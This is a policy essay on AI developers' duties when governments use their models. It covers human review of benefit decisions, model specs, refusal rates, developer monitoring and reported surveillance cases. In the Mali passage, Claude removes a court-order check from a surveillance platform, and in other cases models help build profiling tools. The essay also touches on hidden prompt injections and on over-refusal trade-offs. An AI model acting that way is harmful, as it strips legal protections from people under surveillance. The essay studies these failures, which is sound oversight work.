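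### Refusing one lawful policy and not another

People who approve of Anthropic's refusal may feel differently when a company with other politics refuses. Rozenshtein imagines a future administration whose supplier, perhaps xAI, will not support asylum processing or the enforcement of civil rights law. He thinks the president should be able to drop that supplier, and that anyone who agrees must accept that the present government can drop Anthropic. Dropping a supplier is much milder than trying to cut it off from every defence contractor.

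A developer cannot list every policy it would refuse, but it can state its grounds in advance and apply them to governments of any party. One test is whether it would object to the same use of a model for the opposite political purpose. A developer that will not let a model reject asylum claims without review should also object if a model revokes employers' licences without review for breaking civil rights law. If it objects only to the asylum rejections, it is objecting to the policy rather than the lack of review. A private company may do that, but it should say so and not present its political preference as a safety rule.

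### Democracies, autocracies and governments in between

The argument for deference depends on voters and courts being able to correct the government, so it hardly applies to an autocracy. OpenAI says in its principles for national security work that being an American ally is not enough to qualify as a partner. It also considers democratic governance, individual rights, oversight, the legal framework and the risks of the particular use. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership over "sustained or systemic misalignment".

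OpenAI makes these judgements itself and gives the United States a "distinctive role" as its home jurisdiction. A developer will probably be slowest to downgrade the government that can punish it and is one of its largest customers. Democratic decline is gradual, and each step may be lawful. A developer could reduce its discretion by agreeing beforehand that certain events, such as officials defying a court order or a sharp fall in an independent democracy index, will trigger a review.

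A company can judge the use as well as the country by asking whether the person affected can find out what happened, whether an independent court can stop it, and whether journalists can report it without reprisal. Compiling a list of dissidents for the Chinese police fails all three tests. A secret programme in a healthy democracy may fail the first, and so deserve stricter terms than that country's benefits office. Translating vaccination leaflets for an autocracy's health ministry does little harm even if it fails all three.

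### What the public thinks

Several American polls from February and March 2026 asked about the Pentagon dispute. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 adults commissioned by ITIF, a technology think tank. YouGov (2026) polled for The Economist, and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters.

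| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | 53% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Companies should be able to restrict military use | 44% | 64% | 24% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth | 47% | 78% | 14% |

In each poll, more people favoured the company's side than the military's, which got 29%, 25% and 31% support. But the partisan gap grew from 15 points to 64. The wording explains some of this, since Change Research named Hegseth. Events may also explain some of it, because ITIF's poll came two days before President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. More than half of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

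People seem to care more about protecting personal data than about limiting warfare. In a poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress, 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, said the government should not be able to force companies to give it unrestricted access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data. For military operations, 53% said the same. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Americans split 45% to 44% on military use of AI in surveillance "for security purposes".

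Wiblin cites the YouGov result and asks whether it is democratic to deny people the limits they want. Polls are poor support for that argument, because a legislature can weigh costs that a one-line question leaves out. None of these poll questions concerned benefits or policing. Limits meant to protect unpopular minorities also should not depend on majority approval. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, so many people who accept company limits probably also want laws.

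The evidence about AI company staff is anecdotal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned over the Pentagon deal, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic's Pentagon dispute and military AI governance in 2026* (2026).

### Positions between deference and refusal

A developer could defer to an elected government except where a use would break the law or remove the means of correcting that government. It would refuse to help officials rig an election, evade an audit or hide records from a court. People who favour deference should find this hard to reject, because their own argument relies on elections and courts. OpenAI includes such a rule in its principles, and some researchers want to build obedience to law into the models. But someone must decide what the law forbids. According to Semafor, Altman promised that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became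 legal, because it "violates the Constitution". That puts his reading of the Constitution above the legislature's. The rule would also have done little about Robodebt while the government still insisted the scheme was lawful.

A developer could also set conditions on procedure but not on policy. The legislature could make a benefit as small or as strict as it liked, but the agency would have to tell people it uses AI, have a person review each cut and hear appeals. OpenAI goes some way towards this by saying that it is not the right institution to oversee governments, but that it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate body can do so.

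Such conditions treat governments of every party alike and work well for welfare, but they are not entirely neutral. Having a person spend 15 minutes on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices would have required about 130 full-time reviewers, and that cost would have changed the policy, probably for the better. Some uses, such as censorship, also remain unacceptable even when the government gives notice and hears appeals.

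Finally, a developer could defer to an outside body. O'Keefe proposes that Congress ban AI by default in the areas most open to abuse, such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution. To use a system there, the president would have to submit its design, safeguards, test results, and permitted users and uses, and Congress would have to approve it by ordinary legislation. Officials who wilfully broke the ban and suppliers who wilfully helped them would face penalties. A new expert office, with separate staff for each party, would advise Congress.

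O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and might block useful systems, but thinks automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous. His plan would do less for benefit claimants, because it would exempt many agencies and might approve in advance "narrow" AI systems, which could include a fraud score like Amsterdam's.

In the ITIF poll, an independent scientific or ethics board was the body most trusted to make decisions about AI, but only 22% chose it. The military and AI companies each got 14%. A developer that wants to rely on such a board should check that the board can stop a project. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients opposed Smart Check, but the city still tried it on live applications.

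## Human review as a condition of use

Developers and legislators require human review more often than any other procedural condition, but a signature on a recommendation does not prove that anyone could have found a mistake in it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the authority to reject a recommendation, enough time to check it, and evidence other than the recommendation itself. Someone who sees only a fraud score of 0.8 has no basis for disagreeing with it. The reviewer also needs an employer who does not penalise disagreement even mildly, such as by making staff fill in a form only when they override the system.

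Anthropic requires reviewers to have the training or experience to evaluate the output, and holds them responsible for the accuracy of the agency's decisions. It sets no minimum time for review and does not require the agency to show reviewers the claimant's file. A hurried caseworker could therefore be responsible for errors they had no chance of finding. OpenAI acknowledges in its national security principles that reviewers may defer to a system or "lack the bandwidth" to assess it, and says it will consider whether they can exercise real judgement. Those principles cover security and police work, but not benefits offices.

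Suppliers can also make review harder. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, warns that restrictive procurement contracts can prevent staff from learning about a model, which may lead them to rely on it too much.

#### 400 files a day

Suppose a system flags 400 files a day and the agency has five reviewers, each with seven working hours. Each reviewer gets 80 files and has a little over five minutes per file to read the payslips and letters, check the rule and record a decision. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the five reviewers can do 105 files a day, and the agency would need 20 reviewers to do all 400.

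The problem gets worse if disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. Say a reviewer can approve a recommendation in three minutes but needs 15 to override one, because an override requires written reasons and a supervisor's signature. Approving all 80 files takes four hours, and the remaining three hours are enough to change 15 of those approvals to overrides, or 19% of the files. If 86% of the people flagged were honest, as in the fraud list calculated earlier, correcting every mistake would take each reviewer almost 18 hours a day.

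A developer can ask for the number of files, reviewers and hours before it agrees to a sale, and do this division itself.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption behind these policies, that people can reliably oversee an algorithm.

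One reason human review can fail is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. Police in London, for example, judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of a model's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People also override good advice. American judges have often detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

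Some experiments found less deference to machines. Participants in the Netherlands assessed teachers using a prediction that other evidence contradicted, and they followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A reviewer with that prejudice would let through the errors that hurt minorities most.

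#### A faulty score in Allegheny County

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in a tool used by the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

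For a time the tool calculated some scores from wrong inputs, such as zeros where a family had a record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared staff decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff did not know which scores were wrong, but among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After the visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

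Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, and clearly did so only in the top range. They investigated 66% of all families the tool labelled mandatory and 57% of those it labelled wrongly. Some of these wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation for other reasons. But honest benefit claimants are harmed by scores that are too high, so the Allegheny case is weaker evidence for human review of fraud flags than its overall result suggests.

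De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well partly because they heard the call, could open the county's records and had learned to decide without a score. A caseworker who starts after the tool is in place will not have learned to do that.

#### Advice from language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps to 125 caseworkers who help people apply for benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. A control group of 31 answered unaided. The other 94 saw a suggestion with each question that appeared to come from a chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

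Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of questions correctly, while those with the most accurate chatbot suggestions answered 76% correctly. But caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so they could not tell good chatbots from bad ones.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
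|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. If u, c and w are the caseworkers' scores with no suggestion, a correct one and a wrong one, suggestions help on average once the chatbot is right more often than

(u − w) / (c − w)

This assumes that people follow a less accurate chatbot about as readily as a more accurate one, as they did here. Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers on hard questions. On easy questions, they would do better without the chatbot unless it is right more than 80% of the time, though that figure is rough because it is based on only four easy questions.

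These caseworkers advise clients and do not decide claims. The researchers asked them not to look anything up, so a reviewer who can consult the policy manual should catch more errors. But nobody in the experiment had 80 files to finish by the end of the day, and a reviewer with that workload might catch fewer.

A larger experiment tested whether reviewers catch discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025), also part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Trials with public officials are rarer. One in Pakistan covered 1,559 trial judges, according to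 The Decoder, but it tested whether AI makes courts more productive, and higher productivity wouldn't show that judges catch more mistakes.

#### Officials also make mistakes without AI

A government could reply that unaided officials are a poor standard to defend. The Los Angeles caseworkers got half the questions wrong on their own, and Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before Smart Check. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, reports that when an AI system is better than people at a task, adding a person tends to make the result less accurate than the AI alone.

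This is a good argument for using AI advice and for not assuming that a reviewer improves it, but a weaker one for letting a model refuse benefits by itself. Different caseworkers make different mistakes, while a model that misreads one type of payslip will probably misread it in every file. A person can also notice when a rule does not fit a case, an ability that a test with fixed answers does not measure. The agency should compare officials alone, the model alone and the two together on the same past cases before it decides how to divide the work.

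### When a score counts as the decision

European law gives agencies a reason to involve a person in decisions, even one who does very little. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the right applies when a decision is about an individual, is solely automated, and has legal or similarly significant effects. Under one exception, a legislature can still let a benefits agency automate such decisions if the law provides suitable safeguards.

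Green notes that, under the British regulator's guidance, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 by having an official sign whatever the computer recommends, because the article still covers a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped".

The EU's Court of Justice addressed a less obvious way around the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German company SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to banks. A bank then decides whether to lend, so the score could be seen as only preparation for the decision. But a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by splitting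 the work between them.

The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extended Article 22 to companies that only supply scores. The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose caseworkers refuse almost everyone below a certain score. The integrator that built the scoring tool would more likely be responsible than the developer of the language model inside it, though the SCHUFA case did not involve separate companies in these roles. A fraud score that only starts an investigation is harder to classify, because the agency can argue that any later refusal rests on what the investigators found.

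The European Commission has since proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). By March 2026, a draft from the EU's member governments appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to be aware of this bias. They describe the split of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. Awareness is a modest goal, because automation bias persists even when people are told to verify the output.

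### Reviewing only the refusals

An agency can give reviewers more time per file by having them check only decisions that go against the claimant, as Anthropic's policy allows. Suppose a model recommends granting 700 of 1,000 claims in full. If five reviewers have about two minutes per file when they check all 1,000, they would have about seven when they check only the other 300.

Decisions that go against the claimant can be hard to recognise. Suppose someone is entitled to £400 a month, but the model counts a one-off gift as regular income and recommends £340. The agency's system records the claim as approved. Anthropic requires review of a reduced amount, but a new claim may have no earlier payment to compare it with. If the agency has only the model's figure for the full entitlement, £340 looks like a full award and no one reviews it. The claimant may not notice the error either, because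 the letter says "approved".

Other claimants lose without ever receiving a decision. If the model keeps requesting more documents until the claimant gives up, the agency may record the claim as withdrawn.

A random sample would find many of these errors. Checking 2% of the 700 daily approvals means reviewing 14 files, which would take one reviewer less than five hours at 20 minutes each. The agency should also send reviewers any award that is lower than the claimant requested or previously received, and any claim it closes without a decision.

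### Testing whether review works

A developer that requires human review can also require evidence that the review works. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. It is hard to interpret alone, because a rate of 2% may mean that the model is nearly always right or that reviewers approve almost everything without checking. European guidance treats constant agreement as a warning sign, but Green points out that an agency should improve or stop using a model that needs frequent correction.

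Planted errors make the override rate easier to interpret. The agency mixes a few test files with known answers into the queue, some with wrong recommendations, and counts how many of the errors reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. An agency with 400 files a day could plant 50 errors a month among about 8,000 real files. If reviewers caught 30 of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 45% and 75%, which is precise enough to tell careful review from rubber-stamping. The test files should be invented or long settled, so no claimant loses money if a reviewer misses the error.

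The test also needs files in which the model is right, because reviewers can introduce errors. The share of decisions that are wrong after review is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × h

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of those that reviewers catch, and h is the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly change. If a model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors but spoil 3% of its correct recommendations, 4.9% of decisions are still wrong. Review has barely changed the total. If all the recommendations were refusals, though, wrongful refusals would have fallen from 5% to 2%, and most of the remaining errors would be payments to people who did not qualify. A legislature might well prefer that.

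Time per file is the easiest measure to collect because the software already records it. An average can hide a reviewer who closes half the files in 20 seconds each, so the agency should report how many files reviewers closed in under a minute and whether they opened the evidence. Time alone proves little about how carefully people review, since the Los Angeles caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds a question with suggestions, good or bad, and 38 without.

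The agency can compare reviewed decisions with the results of appeals. Because few people appeal, it can also have experts decide a random sample of the cases again without seeing the model's recommendation. Even among fraud findings that involved an investigator, Michigan eventually reversed 44%.

If the results are poor, the agency can ask reviewers to record their own decision before they see the model's. Green cites experiments in which this improved joint decisions. Recording decisions first takes longer, but it shows how often the model changes a reviewer's mind and whether those changes improve the decision.

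An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require tests of human oversight. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. This process would be too slow for a tool that sorts payslips, but it is reasonable for one that recommends cutting people's benefits.

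## What the model can refuse and what the developer can monitor

Human review starts after a model has made its recommendation, but a developer can intervene earlier by training the model to refuse some kinds of work. It can also monitor for customers who get the model to do that work anyway. Because the refusal is trained into the model, it may protect someone even when there are two other firms between the developer and the agency.

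### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish a long description of how they want their models to behave and train the models to follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists "persecution or mass surveillance" alongside genocide and torture as harms the company's models should never facilitate. It also rules out "targeted or scaled exclusion" and uses that erode people's participation in civic life. These red lines cover every deployment. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but left the red lines unchanged (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

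The red lines do not define mass surveillance. In a May 2026 letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described them as preventing "mass domestic surveillance", which would leave out a government that watches another country's population. Its principles for national security work also cover only domestic surveillance. They rule out unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, and particular abuses such as retaliation and faked evidence. A model would refuse different requests depending on which of these it had learned.

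Within its red lines, the Model Spec ranks instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of the customer who builds a product on the model, then those of the person typing. Text inside a document has no authority by default. In a benefits office, the agency's standing instructions therefore outrank the caseworker's, and the model is supposed to ignore a command hidden in a payslip. It may not always do so, and OpenAI lists mistakenly obeying hidden instructions among the risks.

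OpenAI gives customers wide latitude partly because it expects those with overly restrictive rules to lose business in an open market. That reasoning does not apply to a benefits agency, whose claimants have nowhere else to go. Another reason for this latitude, given in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, is that the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to its view of what is good for society.

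Mowshowitz reads the 2026 version as saying that a model should warn people who seem to be making a mistake and then respect their decision. For welfare work, a warning may be more useful than a refusal. A model asked to write Robodebt's software could point out that annual income is poor evidence of fortnightly income, and ask which law allows the estimate. The agency could still go ahead, but it could not later claim that it had not been warned.

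Anthropic relies more on character than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic intends Claude to have and describes itself as directly shaping how Claude behaves. According to Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The comparison is helpful if an official wants a list of opposition leaders to arrest, but it gives little guidance on a fraud score, which can ruin people without changing who governs.

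Both documents describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully behave as its Model Spec describes.

### Replacing the officials who might have refused

An unlawful order usually needs many people to carry it out, and any of them can stall, leak or refuse. Such work may soon need far fewer people, as a Chinese case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 suggests. A unit that gathered intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church. Anthropic gives no reason to think that the earlier analysts had objected, so shrinking the unit may have removed little resistance. The same change would remove more in a country where officials do sometimes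 refuse.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe said he fears "AI henchmen", agents that are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law for whoever directs them. In an article for Lawfare, he and his co-authors propose that governments should use agents for high-stakes work only if developers have trained them to refuse to violate a core set of laws. These laws, which include constitutional and criminal law, protect people's basic interests, their legal rights and political institutions.

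In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical assessment, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies the framework's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights. At present, when the law forbids an official to open a file and a program opens it, a court has to look for the person responsible. Under the proposal, the prohibition would also apply to the program.

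The proposal partly answers the complaint that an unelected company is making policy, because legislators and courts write the law that the agent follows. It works best against plainly illegal orders, such as destroying records a court has asked for. It is much less useful when the law serves repression. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but Chinese courts do not enforce the guarantee against the state. An agent told to follow Chinese law would have to follow either the constitution's text or the courts' practice, and the developer would in effect have made that choice in training.

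### What a model cannot know

A model often receives only one task. If someone asks for code that matches phone numbers to names, the code could serve a telephone company's billing department or an intelligence service's watchlist. OpenAI notes that a model running inside a customer's product cannot detect whether a separate person is using it.

Legal authority is even harder to check. Suppose police need a court order to see someone's call records. An officer can type that a judge has signed one, and the model cannot contact the court to confirm it. It would be safer for the software around the model to require the order's number and check it against the court's register before releasing any records, although whoever controls the software can remove that check.

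Refusals also obstruct lawful work. A child protection worker has to summarise descriptions of abuse, and an asylum officer has to read threats. Suppose an agency gives a model a million tasks a year, of which ten are unlawful. If the model refuses nine of those ten and 0.1% of the lawful tasks, it will refuse about 1,000 lawful tasks a year.

An agency in that position would do better to send each refusal to a person who can approve the task than to use a model that refuses less, which is what it will ask for. Reviewing 1,000 refusals a year at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one employee's time. That employee should not report to the official who gave the order, or the nine unlawful tasks will be approved as well.

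### Government versions that refuse less

Anthropic announced in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, built for American national security agencies, refuse less when they handle classified information. That makes sense for an analyst studying terrorist plots, who needs a model that will read about them. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, published by the California Law Review, points out that Claude's constitution does not govern the version deployed to the military, as Anthropic acknowledges. The limits in the Pentagon dispute came from the contract. People can therefore learn little from the constitution about what the military's model would refuse to do to them.

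OpenAI presents its own arrangement as stricter. It says it does not give the Defense Department models with their "guardrails off", and that other AI companies have reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI competes with these companies and does not name them or give evidence, though its description is consistent with Anthropic's announcement.

"Refuses less" could mean that a model will read a classified report, or that it will draw up a list of protesters. A developer could show which is true by giving the same test requests to the public and government versions of its model and publishing the share that each refuses, by category. It would not have to reveal the requests. No developer appears to have done this.

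### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring usually begins with classifiers that score each request or answer for signs of a forbidden use. A classifier can block a request immediately or flag it, and staff then review accounts with many flags. If something looks serious, investigators search for connected accounts and compare what they find with outside information. For example, Anthropic found one Kenyan propaganda operation after a tip from OpenAI. The company may then warn the customer, suspend the account or close it.

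Counting flags by account makes illegitimate surveillance much easier to find. Suppose 10,000 organisations each send a model 1,000 requests a day, and ten of them are conducting illegitimate surveillance. In those ten, 5% of requests break the rules. A classifier catches half of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other requests. It produces about 250 correct flags and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one flag in 41 is correct. But an ordinary customer gets roughly one flag a day, while each of the ten gets about 26.

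Real errors are not spread evenly across customers. A human rights group that documents torture could easily collect more flags than a security service that asks for routine database code. A person therefore has to read some of the flagged material before the company acts, which is possible only if the company has kept it.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. It received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, equal to about 3% of appeals. These figures cover every kind of violation and do not show how many accounts belonged to public bodies. A low reversal rate is also weak evidence that the bans were right when the company that imposed them decides the appeals.

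### Surveillance operations that Anthropic found

Anthropic reported several other operations in September 2026 besides the two Chinese ones that scored speech. They differ most in how far each had progressed before the company noticed it.

In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial surveillance platform for, or on behalf of, a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace. Public sources suggest that S2T is an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The platform mapped the locations of social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf and sorted the users into six groups, such as clerical, military and diaspora. It then wrote briefings in formal Arabic, probably for customers in the Gulf. The builders had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts. The design closely matched an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023.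 The platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages in the brochure, which included breaking into people's devices, had reached real targets.

The Iranian operation was already part of a working bureaucracy. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, and has high confidence that they are associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, from which it picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, based in the city of Qom, used Claude to build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected social media users' identities. Both units fed data into a central system called Arman, where each person's file had a tab headed "action" and fields for their national identity number, beliefs, criminal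 record and social media accounts.

Claude declined the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. In a separate Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria, Claude refused to help with covert interrogation but helped with much of the rest, including messages meant to recruit informants. Requests that mention a victim are probably easier for a model to recognise as harmful than requests for a tool, but a tool can do far more harm because it keeps working after the conversation ends.

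#### Mali

The clearest case is in Mali, where one Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used the model to do most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile networks. That is roughly one per inhabitant, though many people own several.

It collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a person's voice when they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric register. A language model then writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an official enters. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented abductions and detentions of opposition figures and journalists by Mali's security services. Anthropic does not report which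 people the service requested dossiers on.

Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. The component that writes dossiers used to check for one, but Claude removed that check at the user's request. The check is now off by default, and the system keeps the data indefinitely.

Of the cases in Anthropic's report, this one most strongly supports law-following AI. The request itself was to remove a legal safeguard from a surveillance system, so the model did not have to guess what a piece of ordinary code was for. A model trained to stop at such requests could have refused, or asked what had replaced the court order. The consultant might still have made the change, but would have had to do it personally.

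Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept running. It operates on the service's own computers with locally hosted language models, so it did not depend on Claude once the software was finished. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Axios that other surveillance operators had also moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. A ban can stop work on new features, and perhaps repairs. When a model is used to write software, it therefore matters most how early the developer notices. By that measure, S2T is a better result than Mali, even though both ended in a ban.

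Anthropic does not describe the customer in any of these cases as a government with an open contract. The company loses little by closing an account that a security service has obtained for itself. Suspending access for a benefits agency or an allied army is much harder, and the September report contains no evidence of how Anthropic would handle that.

### How much the developer can see

What a developer can monitor depends on how the agency obtains the model.

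| How the agency gets the model | What the developer can see | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Block requests or suspend the account |
| Through a cloud company | Often none of the requests, though the cloud company may monitor them | Ask the cloud company to act |
| Under a no-retention contract | Each request as it arrives, but no history to read later | Block requests; investigate very little |
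| On a classified network | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| On the agency's own computers, with downloaded weights | Nothing | Make a claim under the licence, if it has restrictions |

An integrator can make it harder for the developer to see what agencies are doing, even when the developer sells directly. If the integrator sends 50 agencies' requests through one account, the developer in the example above would see about 50 flags on a normal day and 75 if one agency was conducting surveillance. The developer might notice the rise but could not tell which agency had caused it.

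Under a no-retention contract, the developer deletes each request after answering it. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule prevents this for its most capable models. But Axios notes that every surveillance case in the September report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the newer and more powerful Fable or Mythos class. Rules that apply only to the strongest models may miss the work that security services do with AI.

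How much a developer can see of its model's use on a classified network can vary. Anthropic could not directly see how the Defense Department used its model, while OpenAI says it can check for forbidden uses itself. In its later principles, OpenAI accepts that its view of some sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

#### The privacy cost of watching

The requests an agency sends to a model contain citizens' files. If Maryland put all of its benefit documents through a model and the developer kept them for 30 days, the developer would hold about 150,000 documents at any moment, including details of people's earnings, addresses and illnesses. Hackers could steal them, and another part of the government could demand them.

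Logging requests is hard to justify for benefits work, because the logs would seldom reveal a wrongful refusal. Logs of intelligence work would reveal much more, but the customer has good reasons not to let a private company read them. A developer can limit the exposure of private information by keeping only flagged requests, or by removing names before its staff read them. Removing names makes some abuses harder to find, since a reviewer could no longer see that an official had asked about the same journalist forty times. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve that pattern.

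### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The best-known case of a company suspending service to an allied government began with reporting by journalists. In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in huge numbers on Microsoft's cloud. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said its reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

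After the new reports, Microsoft opened a second review, and in September it disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its reviewers did not read the stored material because the company had promised customers privacy. They relied on Microsoft's business records, including how much storage the unit was using in the Netherlands. Those records supported parts of the reporting.

Microsoft had held them all along but needed somebody outside to tell it what to look for. As in Mali, the operation may have survived, since The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out within days of the first articles. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, which suggests that a supplier can withdraw one service from a government without withdrawing them all.

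### Who else could watch

A public oversight body could hold the logs instead of the developer. It would have legal authority to read citizens' files, and it could compare the model's recommendations with what the agency did. OpenAI favours a similar approach for high-risk government work. It wants officials with the authority and expertise to oversee how an agency uses the model, with audit logs and misuse classifiers where the risk is great enough. It also offers to help oversight bodies use AI for this task.

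The agency must not be able to edit the logs. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that deleting or changing a record creates a mismatch the oversight body can detect, provided it keeps its own copy of the codes. The body has to search the logs as well as sample them. A random sample of 300 of 150,000 files would let it estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. But if an official had used the system against ten critics, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including any of them.

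An oversight body is useless if the government controls it, as Mali's government probably would. It can be valuable in a country with an independent auditor or data protection regulator, where a developer has less reason to keep the files itself.

Where no such body exists, aggregate reports are the easiest substitute. The counts of flags and successful appeals that would have exposed Michigan's system contain no personal data, and Microsoft's storage records show that even billing figures can corroborate an allegation. Totals are less likely to reveal a small, targeted abuse, and an agency that compiles them can falsify them, so the developer or cloud company should check them against its own records of volume.

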